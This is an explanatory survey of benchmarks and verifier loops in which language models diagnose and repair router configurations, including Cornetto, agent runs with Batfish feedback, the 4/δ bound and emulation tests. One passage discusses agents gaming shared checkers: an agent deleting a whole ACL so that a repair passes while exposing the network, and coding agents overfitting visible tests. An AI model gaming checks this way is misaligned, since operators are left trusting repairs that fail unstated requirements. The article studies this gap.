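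Protogeros and colleagues sampled sets of two to eight faults until every feasible pair of fault types had appeared together, which took 50 sets. They added 27 sets with one fault each and applied all 77 to a small network (under 50 routers), a medium one (50 to 100) and a large one (over 100). Of the resulting 231 scenarios, 81 have a single fault and 150 have several.

The networks have 20 to 754 routers, with an average of 86. A network's configuration files contain 16,100 lines on average and 200,000 at most. The faults change 0.44% of these lines on average, usually on a handful of routers, but in the worst scenario they change almost half of the network's forwarding requirements.

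### Mining requirements from a working network

Cornetto scores each repair against a precise statement of what the network should do. Nobody could write these statements by hand for 231 networks, and Birkner's APNIC blog post *Config2Spec* (2021) explains that doing so is nearly impossible even for one. The complete specification of Internet2, an American research network, has several thousand statements, and such requirements build up over years as engineers come and go.

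Cornetto instead derives the requirements from the working network, before the program injects any faults. It uses the graph algorithms that Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Config2Spec*, developed for extracting specifications from configurations. Batfish first computes where each router sends traffic for each prefix. For every prefix, these decisions form a forwarding graph, a diagram with an arrow from each router to the next one on the way. Suppose that prefix p is behind router E and that the graph contains these paths:

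```
A -> B -> D -> E -> p
A -> C -> D -> E -> p
```

A sixth router, F, has no route to p. The algorithm arranges the routers that can reach p in a dominator tree, in which the routers above a given router are the ones that its traffic cannot avoid. E is at the root, D is below E, and A, B and C are all below D. A is not below B or C, because its traffic can use either one. The requirements follow from the tree and the paths:

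- A, B, C, D and E can reach p.
- F cannot reach p.
- Traffic from A, B and C to p always passes through D.
- Traffic from A to p spreads over two paths.

Every combination of a router and a prefix produces at least one requirement, so the lists average 12,700 requirements per network, and the longest has 598,000.

Birkner stresses that a mined specification describes what a network does, which may differ from what its operator intended. In Cornetto the original network is correct by definition, so this difference cannot hide a fault, but it can make the scoring too strict. If a repair sent A's traffic to p by a path that avoided D, A's users would probably notice nothing, but the program would mark the requirement about D as violated, even if D was on the old path only by chance.

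Many mined requirements may be side effects of this kind. Birkner and colleagues originally designed their system to keep only requirements that hold under every failure of up to a chosen number of links. In a network of 158 routers, about 18% of the requirements that held in one environment still held whichever single link failed, and 0.8% held under every failure of up to two links. Some of the others were surely intentional. For example, a router with only one link is supposed to reach its destinations, but no configuration can keep it connected if that link fails. But a requirement that stops holding whenever traffic takes a backup path often just describes the current path.

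### What the model receives and returns

The prompt contains the network's topology, the list of violated requirements and the faulty configuration files. In 98% of cases the whole prompt fits within the models' input limits; otherwise Cornetto truncates the files. The model has to list the routers it identifies as faulty, describe the faults and give its corrections.

It writes each correction as a piece of existing text and a replacement. Suppose that R1 and R2 share a link. R2's address has the mask 255.255.255.252, which covers a block of four addresses, but a fault has given R1's end a mask that covers 256. A model could correct R1's file like this:

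```
search:   ip address 10.0.7.1 255.255.255.0
replace:  ip address 10.0.7.1 255.255.255.252
```

The search text must appear exactly once in the file. Protogeros and colleagues chose this format because the usual format for software patches requires counting lines, which language models often get wrong. Their program also tolerates small copying errors. If it cannot parse a model's answer, the model gets one more chance to correct the format, but no feedback on whether its repair works.

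### The fix score and the regression rate

A repair can leave old violations in place and create new ones, called regressions. Let F be the number of violated requirements that the repair fixes, U the number that remain violated, and R the number of previously satisfied requirements that it breaks. The two scores are:

Fix score = F / (F + U + R)

Regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a network starts with 10 violations, and a repair fixes 6 of them but causes 5 new ones. Then F = 6, U = 4 and R = 5. The fix score is 6/15 = 40%, and the regression rate is 5/15 = 33%. Without the new violations, the fix score would have been 60%.

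The regression rate compares the number of requirements a repair breaks with the number that were violated before it, not with the number that were healthy. If this network had 12,700 requirements, 5 regressions would be only about 0.04% of the healthy ones. The formula makes sense for a repair, but the same number of regressions counts for more in a mildly broken network than in a badly broken one.

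Both scores count requirements, so they can differ a lot from the share of faults that a model corrects. If two faults block the same route, correcting only one restores nothing, so the fix score is zero. If one of eight faults causes nearly all the violations, correcting that one alone can bring the score close to 100%. Protogeros and colleagues therefore also report the success rate, the share of scenarios in which a repair fixes every violation and causes no regressions.

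### How nine models performed

The table shows the published averages. The three outcomes in the formulas add up to 100%, so the share of violations left unresolved can be calculated from the other two scores.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Unresolved | Fully correct repairs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
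| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 49.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 52.3% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 53.3% | 16.9% | $0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | 90.6% | Probably 3% | $0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | 96.3% | Probably 1% | Not given |

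The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced a fully correct repair in about 59 of the 231 scenarios. An operator who installed its repairs unchecked would have been left with the original fault or a new one about three times out of four. A verifier with the same requirements would have rejected all of the faulty repairs. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that models of this quality are best used to assist human engineers, and that safe automation needs a verifier to check each repair before anyone installs it.

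The fix score exaggerates the differences between the leading models. GPT-5.2 scored 13.6 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, but it fully repaired only about three more scenarios, a difference of 1.2 points. Most of its lead in fix score therefore came from partial repairs. With 231 scenarios, each model's rate of fully correct repairs has a sampling error of almost three points, so the ranking of the top four by that rate could easily change with a different set of scenarios.

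Partial repairs may restore service for many users, but they can also do harm. Dividing the regression rate by the fix score gives a rough measure of the damage per repair, which is 0.08 for Claude 4.5 Opus, 0.15 for GPT-5.2 and 0.38 for GPT-5 mini. Claude 4.5 Opus left more than half of the problem unsolved but seldom made it worse.

The regression rate alone is misleading for the two weakest models, because a model that changes nothing has a regression rate of zero. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest rate in the table, 2.0%, but it fixed almost nothing. For both GPT-OSS-20B and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the regression rate was higher than the fix score, so on balance they tended to leave the networks slightly worse than before.

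Some weak models do cause regressions. Asadli and colleagues, from the same research group, later ran GLM-4.7 and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, on the same scenarios. In single attempts, the regression rate for open models reached 34.2%. For GPT-5 mini, they report the same fix score as in the table but a regression rate of 13.3% instead of 12.8%, so small differences between published rates mean little.

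The original table lists the success rates of the two weakest models as 0.03 and 0.01 in a column of percentages. These can't be percentages, because a single success in 231 scenarios would be 0.43%. They are probably fractions, which would make the success rates about 3% and 1%, or roughly seven and two scenarios.

### Network size, number of faults and context

Repairs became worse and regressions more common as the input grew longer. Each set of faults appears in one small, one medium and one large network, so the large networks do not have more faults to correct, and the decline probably comes from size itself. A larger network has more files to search, more requirements to satisfy and more ways for an edit on one router to affect traffic elsewhere.

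Protogeros and colleagues found that models almost always did better with the complete set of files than with only the files that the faults had changed. The smaller set was an ideal version of giving the model fewer files, because it left out thousands of irrelevant lines and the model didn't have to search for the faulty files.

The R1 and R2 example suggests a reason. R1's file alone does not show that its mask is wrong, because 255.255.255.0 is an ordinary value. Comparing it with R2's file reveals the mismatch, but R2's file is correct, so the model in this test would not have received it. Many of the faults are mismatches between two routers' configurations, and the correct file is often the best evidence of what the other should contain.

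In another test, the model first chose which files to see. The results depended on how well it chose, because it could not repair a file it hadn't requested. GPT-5 mini selected 82.6% of the faulty routers' files, and its fix score rose by 5.7 points while its regression rate fell by 2.0 points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash selected only 68.1%, and its fix score fell by 4.7 points.

As the number of faults increased, the faults that the models named were slightly more likely to be real, but the models missed a much larger share of the faults that were there. Protogeros and colleagues suggest that several faults produce more symptoms, which makes it easier to find one of them, and that the models then often stop looking.

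A fully correct repair also becomes less likely as the number of faults grows. A model that corrected each fault with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, would correct all of eight faults only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. Nearly two thirds of the scenarios contain several faults, so the overall success rates are probably lower than they would be for the single mistakes that engineers often face.

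Fix scores were also generally lower in scenarios where the faults had broken a larger share of the requirements. GPT-5.1's scores fell most sharply, while GPT-5.2 still did fairly well, perhaps because it was better at tracing many symptoms back to a few causes.

### Why a correct diagnosis was often not enough

Cornetto scores the diagnosis separately from the repair. It scores the list of faulty routers by combining the share of listed routers that are really faulty with the share of faulty routers that the model listed. Three language models judge the written description by comparing it with the true list of faults. Two of these judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, were also among the nine models tested, but judging is much easier than diagnosis because they were given the correct answers.

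GPT-5.2 scored 76.5% for finding the faulty routers and 76.8% for its descriptions. Both scores were well above its fix score of 57.8% and three times its success rate. Across the models, diagnosis quality correlated only moderately with repair quality. In one group of cases, the repair failed despite a good diagnosis.

Protogeros and colleagues do not break these failures down by cause. One likely cause is that naming a fault is easier than choosing the right edit. A model may correctly report that the masks on R1 and R2 differ, then change the mask on R2, which makes the two ends match but can create an overlap with other links' addresses. In 2023, GPT-4 similarly tried to correct the missing "ge 24" but wrote invalid Juniper syntax.

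Another probable cause is that requirements depend on several routers at once. Suppose one fault stops a router from announcing a prefix and a second makes its neighbor reject that prefix. A model that finds and repairs only the first fault has diagnosed it correctly, but the prefix is still unreachable. The judges give partial credit for finding one of the two faults, while Batfish shows that no traffic arrives.

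### How far the results apply

The faults resemble real ones, but a program chose and combined them. Real errors often follow a recent change, so engineers can start by examining what changed. In Cornetto, a scenario may contain up to eight faults that share nothing except that their types had not yet appeared together in another scenario. The configurations are also artificial, unlike files that several engineers have edited over the years.

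The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because the model receives an exact list of violated requirements. An operator may have only a few alarms and customer complaints, and first has to work out which traffic is affected.

The requirements also describe only one environment, with no link failures, so even a repair counted as fully correct in the table may fail when a link goes down. Protogeros and colleagues argue that models should master this case before being tested on link failures.

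Newer models have since superseded the leading models in the table and would probably score higher. The repository, nsg-ethz's *Cornetto Benchmark*, has no leaderboard, but its sample commands use GPT-5.4 mini, which came out after the original tests. Anyone can test a new model on the 231 scenarios. To keep the answers out of future training data, the public version omits the correct configurations and the lists of injected faults for all but one scenario, which serves as a worked example.

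## Repairing misconfigured networks with the verifier available as a tool

In Cornetto's original test, the model had one attempt and received no feedback from the verifier. In June 2026 Asadli and colleagues ran the same 231 scenarios with an agent, a language model that works in steps and chooses a tool at each step, with the verifier as one of the tools. They also ran the agent without the verifier, which separates the effect of verification from the effect of working in steps.

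### How the agent works

The agent starts with general instructions and a budget, usually 30 steps. At each step, the model writes down its reasoning, calls one tool and reads the result. The tools let it:

- list the routers, the links between them and the violated requirements
- read one router's configuration file
- replace a piece of text in a file
- run the verifier
- undo all edits since the last successful verification
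- submit the repair.

The agent edits a working copy of the files. If it runs out of steps, the program submits the working copy as it stands. Tool output takes up a lot of the model's input, so a placeholder replaces any output more than five steps old, while the model's own reasoning stays in the input.

The verifier tool runs Batfish on the working copy. It reports which violations the edits have fixed, which remain, and which previously satisfied requirements the edits have broken, but it does not identify the faulty lines. Agents typically looked at the violated requirements and the topology first, and spent most of their steps reading files. They called the verifier only two or three times per task.

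### Gains without verifier feedback

Asadli and colleagues report that agents outperformed single attempts by 12% in repair and 17% in safety, averaged over four models. These figures seem to be percentage points of the fix score and the regression rate. In their abstract, they partly credit the agents' ability to check repairs repeatedly. But in the runs behind these averages, the agents received no verifier feedback, and Batfish scored only the final submission.

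The gains must therefore come from the rest of the setup, which lets the model read files on demand, edit in several passes, and use more computation. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2% and its regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%, but the cost per task rose fivefold, from $0.018 to $0.091. Asadli and colleagues did not test how well several independent single attempts would do for the same money.

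The agents' written diagnoses were generally worse than those from single attempts. They identified about as many of the real faults but named more faults that did not exist.

### The effect of verifier feedback

Asadli and colleagues then turned on verifier feedback for two of the models, GPT-5 mini and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows the violations left unresolved, calculated from the other two scores.

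| Model | Verifier feedback | Fix score | Regression rate | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 45.2% | 4.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 40.8% | 1.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 18.6% | 5.6% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 20.0% | 2.9% | 77.1% |

Feedback reduced regressions by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B. It did little to improve repair. Qwen3.5-9B's fix score rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 mini's fell by 4.4 points.

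Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made GPT-5 mini more cautious in its edits. The undo tool may have contributed, because it removes every edit since the last successful verification. If an agent makes five good edits and one bad one before it checks, the tool removes all six. The agent also seems to have read less with feedback on. A task cost $0.049 instead of $0.091, and Asadli and colleagues attribute the difference to the long files that the agent reads when it has no verifier.

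The content of the feedback may matter too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had small models plan moves in simple text-based games, with a program that rejected invalid plans. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 of 50 games when the program returned only an error message, 18 when it also identified the rejected command, and 36 when it added a list of valid commands. Cornetto's verifier reports symptoms but does not list valid edits. It could hardly do so, since a configuration file allows far more edits than a game allows moves.

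Some regressions remained because the verifier was only a tool. The agent could still submit a repair that the verifier had found faulty, or run out of steps after a bad edit. The 2023 drafting loop accepted a draft only if it passed the verifier. If Asadli and colleagues had likewise rejected every submission that broke a healthy requirement, the regression rate would have been zero by construction, but they would also have rejected some partial repairs that did more good than harm.

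### Supplying all files at the start

In another test, with feedback on, Asadli and colleagues put the topology, the violated requirements and the configuration files into the first prompt and removed the tools for fetching them. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 40.8% to 49.1%, and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. Qwen3.5-9B's fix score fell from 20.0% to 14.8%, and its regression rate rose from 2.9% to 8.3%.

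Asadli and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini handles long inputs well, so it could use its steps for editing and checking instead of reading. Smaller models often struggle to find the relevant lines in a long input, even when the input fits in their context window.

This was GPT-5 mini's best result, and its setup is the closest match to the single-attempt test, which also gave the model all the files at once. Compared with that test, repeated editing and verification together raised the fix score by 15.2 points and cut the regression rate by 12 points. No run combined repeated editing and all the files without the verifier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from verification.

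### Longer step budgets

The table compares different budgets for GPT-5 mini. In the agent runs, the model fetched the files itself and had verifier feedback.

| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent, 10 steps | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent, 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent, 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

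With 10 steps, the agent repaired less than a single attempt did, probably because it used many of the steps to find and read files. It still caused far fewer regressions. With 20 steps, its fix score was 14.2 points higher, but 30 steps brought no further improvement.

Asadli and colleagues attribute the slight drop at 30 steps to randomness in the model's answers. If a difference of 1.9 points can be random, GPT-5 mini's 4.4-point drop with feedback on is also weak evidence that verification hinders repair. The fall in regressions is more convincing because it appeared in both models.

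The equal costs at 20 and 30 steps suggest that GPT-5 mini seldom used the last ten. That is hard to reconcile with Asadli and colleagues' finding that most agents tended to use their whole budget. For Qwen3.5-9B, longer budgets led to more regressions. The researchers think the model lost track of its earlier work as the history grew.

### One specification for feedback and grading

The verifier tool and the final grader check the same requirements and return the same breakdown, so a last check with no violations guarantees the agent a perfect score. This setup fairly tests whether agents can use a verifier to satisfy a given specification, but not whether the repaired network also meets requirements that the specification leaves out.

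For example, one of Cornetto's faults adds a denial of all traffic at the top of an ACL. The right repair deletes that line. An agent could also restore the traffic by removing the whole ACL, but if the rest of the ACL blocks remote logins from outside, this would expose the network to them. The tool and the grader would both accept this repair, because Cornetto's requirements specify routers, prefixes and paths but not types of traffic. As in the single-attempt test by Protogeros and colleagues, they would also accept a repair that fails when a link goes down.

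The drop in GPT-5 mini's regressions from 4.4% to 1.3% has the same limitation. It was measured on exactly the requirements that the tool reports, and the result may have been different for other requirements.

In programming, code can pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones, which *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) calls test overfitting. The gap can be large: in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, one agent built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. Feedback from visible tests cannot correct errors that those tests miss. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a set of 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. All 15 first answers passed their visible tests, so the feedback loop stopped, but one answer failed the hidden tests.

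The gap is probably smaller in Cornetto. An agent that sees one test can easily satisfy it by accident, but Cornetto checks a long list of requirements for each network. These requirements are all of the same four types, however, so having many of them does not help with a type that is missing.

An experiment could measure the gap by hiding some requirements from the agent. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, does something similar. In most of its tasks, agents can use visible tests freely while they work, and stricter hidden checks determine the score.

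*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether a configuration change has succeeded. An evaluator that the agents cannot access then examines the network independently. In 45 trials, EvidenceNet accepted 32 changes and rejected 13, and the evaluator agreed every time. This agreement is better evidence than a perfect score from a shared checker, but the tasks were custom-made for the study, so the two sets of checks could still have the same omissions.

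### The 4/δ bound

How many steps should a loop of this kind need? Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula. They study loops in which a language model writes a program and a verifier called ESBMC tries to prove it correct. They divide the work into four stages:

1. The model generates the code or its specification.
2. The result compiles without errors.
3. The system finds loop invariants, conditions that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats.
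4. A solver proves the program correct.

Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, which moves the process to the next stage. After a failure, the process repeats the same stage. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next move depends only on the current state. The model assumes that δ is the same at every stage and on every attempt, that earlier failures don't affect later attempts, and that the process never returns to an earlier stage.

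Let E be the average number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ the process is then back where it started:

E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, so E = 1/δ

The average for all four stages is therefore

E[n] = 4/δ

If δ = 0.5, each stage takes two attempts on average and the whole process takes eight. If δ = 0.3, the whole process takes 13.3 attempts on average. For any δ above zero, the process eventually finishes with probability 1.

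4/δ is the average number of attempts, though Dantas and colleagues call it a bound, and single runs often exceed it. With δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and about 36% of runs take more. In one passage the paper instead gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which would be correct if a draft that passed one check went straight on to the next, so that only failures required a new draft. The drafting loop for router configurations works this way, and with δ = 0.5 it would need five drafts on average.

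The paper's theorem also bounds the probability of very long runs, but this part is wrong. The stated bound on the probability of needing more than k attempts is α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant. For δ = 0.5, α is at most 8, so the probability of needing more than 17 attempts would be at most 0.006%. The true value in the model is the probability of at most three successes in 17 attempts, which is 0.64%, about a hundred times higher. An engineer who used the published bound to set a time limit would cut off far more runs than expected.

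Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed the 4/δ formula. A program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theory assumes and added them up, which took about a tenth of a second. It ran no language model or verifier, so the trials confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence that real loops behave as the theory assumes. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice and list tests with real language models as future work.

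### Whether the chance of success stays constant

Experiments on program repair suggest that δ falls quickly. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair code that had failed its tests. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) did the same with the small model Qwen3-4B on harder problems. The table shows the share of still-unsolved tasks that each attempt solved. The first two rows are calculated from Arimbur's cumulative pass rates.

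| Model and tasks | First attempt | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 257 short tasks | 64% | 64% | 38% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same tasks | 56% | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, 444 harder tasks | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen3-4B left 246 of the 444 tasks unsolved after five attempts, whereas about 34 would have remained if it had kept its initial success rate of 40% on each attempt.

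One likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, so those left after the first attempts are mostly hard. If a model solves half of all tasks with a probability of 90% per attempt and the other half with a probability of 10%, its first-attempt success rate is 50%, which suggests an average of two attempts. The true average is 5.6, because the hard tasks take ten attempts on average. Dantas and colleagues take their typical values of δ from published success rates of this kind, so the formula probably underestimates the number of attempts.

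*ConVer* (2026), a system that combines language models with the same verifier, ESBMC, fits this explanation. It was tested on 45 C programs, and more than 93% of those it verified needed only one round of the loop. Yet it failed to verify between 4% and 18% of the set, depending on the language model. If every round had succeeded at the same high rate, a few more rounds would have verified nearly all of the remaining programs.

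A model can also get stuck on a single task, as GPT-4 did with the redistribution error in the translation experiment. Its chance of success depended on the information in the prompt, and repeating the same kind of message did not help. Ray and Goyal found the same pattern in their text-based games, where a model given bare error messages solved no additional games when the limit was raised from four calls to eight.

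*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes the decline as exponential, and *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that such a curve closely fits the results of three models. If the curve continued indefinitely, repeated attempts would no longer guarantee eventual success. For example, if the chance of success is 50% on the first attempt and halves each time, about 29% of tasks remain unsolved however long the loop runs.

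Agents that break earlier fixes violate a different assumption, that the process never moves backward. GPT-4 did this in 2023 when it reintroduced errors it had already corrected. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of advancing one stage and, except at the first stage, a 25% chance of falling back one. The four stages then take an average of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 attempts to pass, including attempts spent repeating earlier stages. The total is 12.25 attempts, compared with 8 if the process never moved backward. The process still finishes eventually, so occasional setbacks are less damaging to the theory than a success rate that falls toward zero.

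Setbacks matter more when nothing stops the model once its answer is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, modeled how accuracy changes as a language model keeps revising its answers without a verifier. If the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers in each round but spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy levels off at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. It approaches 100% only if the model always keeps right answers. A verifier that stops the loop at the first answer it accepts ensures this, to the extent that its specification captures what makes an answer right.

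The agent of Asadli and colleagues also differs from the four-stage chain in that it can stop without succeeding, either by submitting a partial repair or by running out of steps. Even if all the assumptions held, 30 steps would be enough in only 35% of runs with δ = 0.1. Between 10 and 20 steps, GPT-5 mini's fix score rose by about a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%. At the same rate, it would have reached 54% at 30 steps, but it stayed near 41%. This is only a rough test because the fix score measures partial progress, but the result agrees with the programming experiments.

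Dantas and colleagues propose to monitor the success rate during a run and, if it falls below 0.3, to clear the model's history or make its answers more varied. This could help an agent that has lost track of its own edits, as Qwen3.5-9B seems to have done, but it would not supply missing information about the fault. Until someone measures the success rate at each step of network repair, an engineer can set a budget more reliably from a trial than from 4/δ. In the trial with GPT-5 mini, for example, the gains had stopped by 20 steps.

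## Checking configurations by running them in an emulated network

Emulation checks a draft by running it on real router software instead of a model like Batfish's. A program starts a virtual machine or container for each router, connects them and loads the configuration files. It waits for the routers to exchange routes, then runs diagnostic commands and compares their output with the expected results. For example, `show ip route` lists the routes a router has chosen, and `ping` sends a packet to an address and waits for a reply.

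According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of network troubleshooting, container-based emulators make experiments easy to repeat, while platforms such as GNS3 can run a router vendor's own operating system on virtual machines. Many container experiments use the open-source routing software FRRouting instead, but a vendor's commands and ACLs do not translate one-to-one into FRRouting and Linux.

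Running a Cisco image in GNS3 could settle the open question of how Cisco routers combine repeated `match community` lines. A container with FRRouting would only show how FRRouting combines them.

### The GraphCue loop

In December 2025 Qi, Yu and Huang (2025), in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, put emulation into a drafting loop. They took 4,128 cases from FRRouting's public collection and set aside 628 of them for evaluation. Each case has a network layout and a Python script called a driver. The loop works as follows:

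1. A graph neural network converts the target layout into a list of 32 numbers and finds the working reference case with the most similar list.
2. The prompt combines the target layout, the reference case with parts of its configuration, some background knowledge, and constraints on matters such as addresses and names.
3. The language model writes a candidate, which consists of a driver and a configuration file for each device.
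4. The verifier builds the target network in containers, applies the candidate and runs its checks. It returns a pass flag (1 or 0) and a report on the interfaces, the protocol connections between routers, reachability between selected endpoints, addresses and names, with shortened logs.
5. If the flag is 0, the agent turns the report into constraints for the next prompt. A missing protocol connection becomes a neighbor definition with the necessary parameters, and a reachability failure becomes an address correction or a redistribution rule.

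The loop stops when a candidate passes or after 20 rounds. The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Setup | Passed by round 5 | Passed by round 20 | 95% of rounds took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCue | 54.0% | 88.2% | 9 seconds |
| No reference case | 38.0% | 71.8% | 11 seconds |
| Agent without the structured prompt | 25.2% | 53.8% | 14 seconds |

The setup affected the pass rate more than the choice of model did. Four models in the full GraphCue loop passed between 83.2% and 91.6% of the cases, a much narrower range than the one in the table.

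The published figures conflict on how quickly the loop makes progress. According to the table, 54.0% of cases had succeeded by round 5, which implies that on average about 14% of the unsolved cases succeeded in each round up to that point and about 9% in each later round. But Qi and colleagues also state that only 36% of the eventual successes, or 32% of all cases, came by round 5. The rate would then rise from about 7% to 11%. The experiment therefore does not show whether the chance of success declines with each round, as it did in program repair.

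If the configurations pass, the emulated routers formed the expected connections and the selected endpoints could reach each other. The test checks the configurations against a network layout rather than an operator's request, so passing is little evidence that they enforce policies such as no-transit.

The tests themselves may also be weak. *TopoEdge*, a follow-up by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the driver as a script that runs the emulated network and checks assertions about its protocols. The model writes this driver along with the configuration. If the pass flag depends on the model's own assertions, a weak driver could let a faulty configuration through, much as Clarify accepts a faulty stanza when GPT-4 makes the same mistake in the specification.

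### A fine-tuned small model without emulation

SLM_netconfig, also from December 2025, has a similar loop but does not run its configurations. Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, designed it for operators who want to keep their configurations on their own machines. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,097 pairs of questions and Cisco commands. Another small model helped extract the pairs from Cisco's manuals.

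The system's verifier looks for syntax errors, logical inconsistencies and mismatches with the request, and the model revises its answer in response. Lira and colleagues do not name the program that runs these checks. *Large Language Models for Zero Touch Network Configuration Management* (Lira, Caicedo and da Fonseca, 2024) describes an earlier system whose verifier was built on Batfish. Both systems approve configurations by analyzing their text, and the researchers leave validation on devices to future work.

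In a test with 99 requests, SLM_netconfig wrote fully valid syntax for 57% and fully met the goal for 74%, compared with 42% and 64% for the earlier system. At least 17% of SLM_netconfig's configurations therefore counted as meeting the goal even though their syntax was not fully valid. A real router would have rejected some of the commands in those configurations, so emulation would have exposed the problem.

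Emulation can also reveal errors in valid commands. One of the published training examples asks how to enable OSPF on all interfaces. The answer includes this command:

```
network 192.168.1.0 0.0.0.255 area 0
```

A command that enables OSPF only on interfaces with addresses in 192.168.1.0/24 would pass a syntax check, but in an emulated network with other addresses, some routers would fail to connect.

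### NetConfArena and its hidden tests

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well agents configure emulated networks when they have to decide for themselves what to check. The networks run router makers' own software in GNS3. An agent receives the topology and the goals in English and has 20 turns. On each turn it can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait, or submit its work.

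Hidden tests then determine the score. This avoids a limitation of the experiment by Asadli and colleagues, in which the agent's verifier and the grader used the same requirements.

The benchmark has 96 task templates. BGP accounts for 41 of them and MPLS, a method of forwarding packets by short labels, for 31. The others cover OSPF, the older protocol RIP, static routes and tunnels. Liu and colleagues generated five versions of each template with different names, addresses and other parameters, for a total of 480 tasks. They ran four models on every task, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. These eight settings produced 3,840 runs.

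The tasks come from manuals, tutorials and practice labs. A language model divided each task's goals into small parts and wrote a test for each part, and people reviewed the results. Scripts then applied a reference solution in the emulator to confirm that it passed the tests. This step catches tests that are wrong or too strict, but it misses tests that are too weak, because the reference solution would pass those too.

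Some tests seem weak. In one BGP template, the test for "full reachability" only checks whether one router's BGP table contains four prefixes. The test sends no packets, and a BGP table can include routes that the router cannot use.

### Full passes and average scores

A run counts as a full pass only if it passes every test for its task. The average score gives partial credit, so it is always higher. If p is the share of full passes and f is the average score of the other runs, the overall average is

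S = p + (1 − p)f

The last column of the table gives f, calculated from the published values of S and p.

| Model | Thinking | Average score (S) | Full passes (p) | Average score of failed runs (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 31% |
| qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% | 40% |
| qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 55% |
| qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 53% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 75% |
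| deepseek-v4-flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% | 67% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 74% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 47% |

With thinking off, deepseek-v4-flash failed about a third of the tasks but still had an average score of 91.4%, because its failed runs passed three quarters of their tests. Full passes matter more to an operator than the average score, since one missing BGP session can make the rest of a configuration useless.

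Similarity to the reference solution was a poor guide to success. When deepseek-v4-flash used thinking, its full-pass rate rose by 13.8 percentage points, but its files became slightly less similar to the reference. In *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration*, which proposes a related benchmark, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat any run that passes all its tests as correct, however much its commands differ from the reference.

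Results also varied between versions of the same template. In the median setting, these differences accounted for 57% of the variation in scores. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the changed parameters from randomness in the models' answers. Either way, one success is weak evidence that an agent can handle a type of task reliably.

The DeepSeek models date from April 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

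### Why thinking lowered the best result

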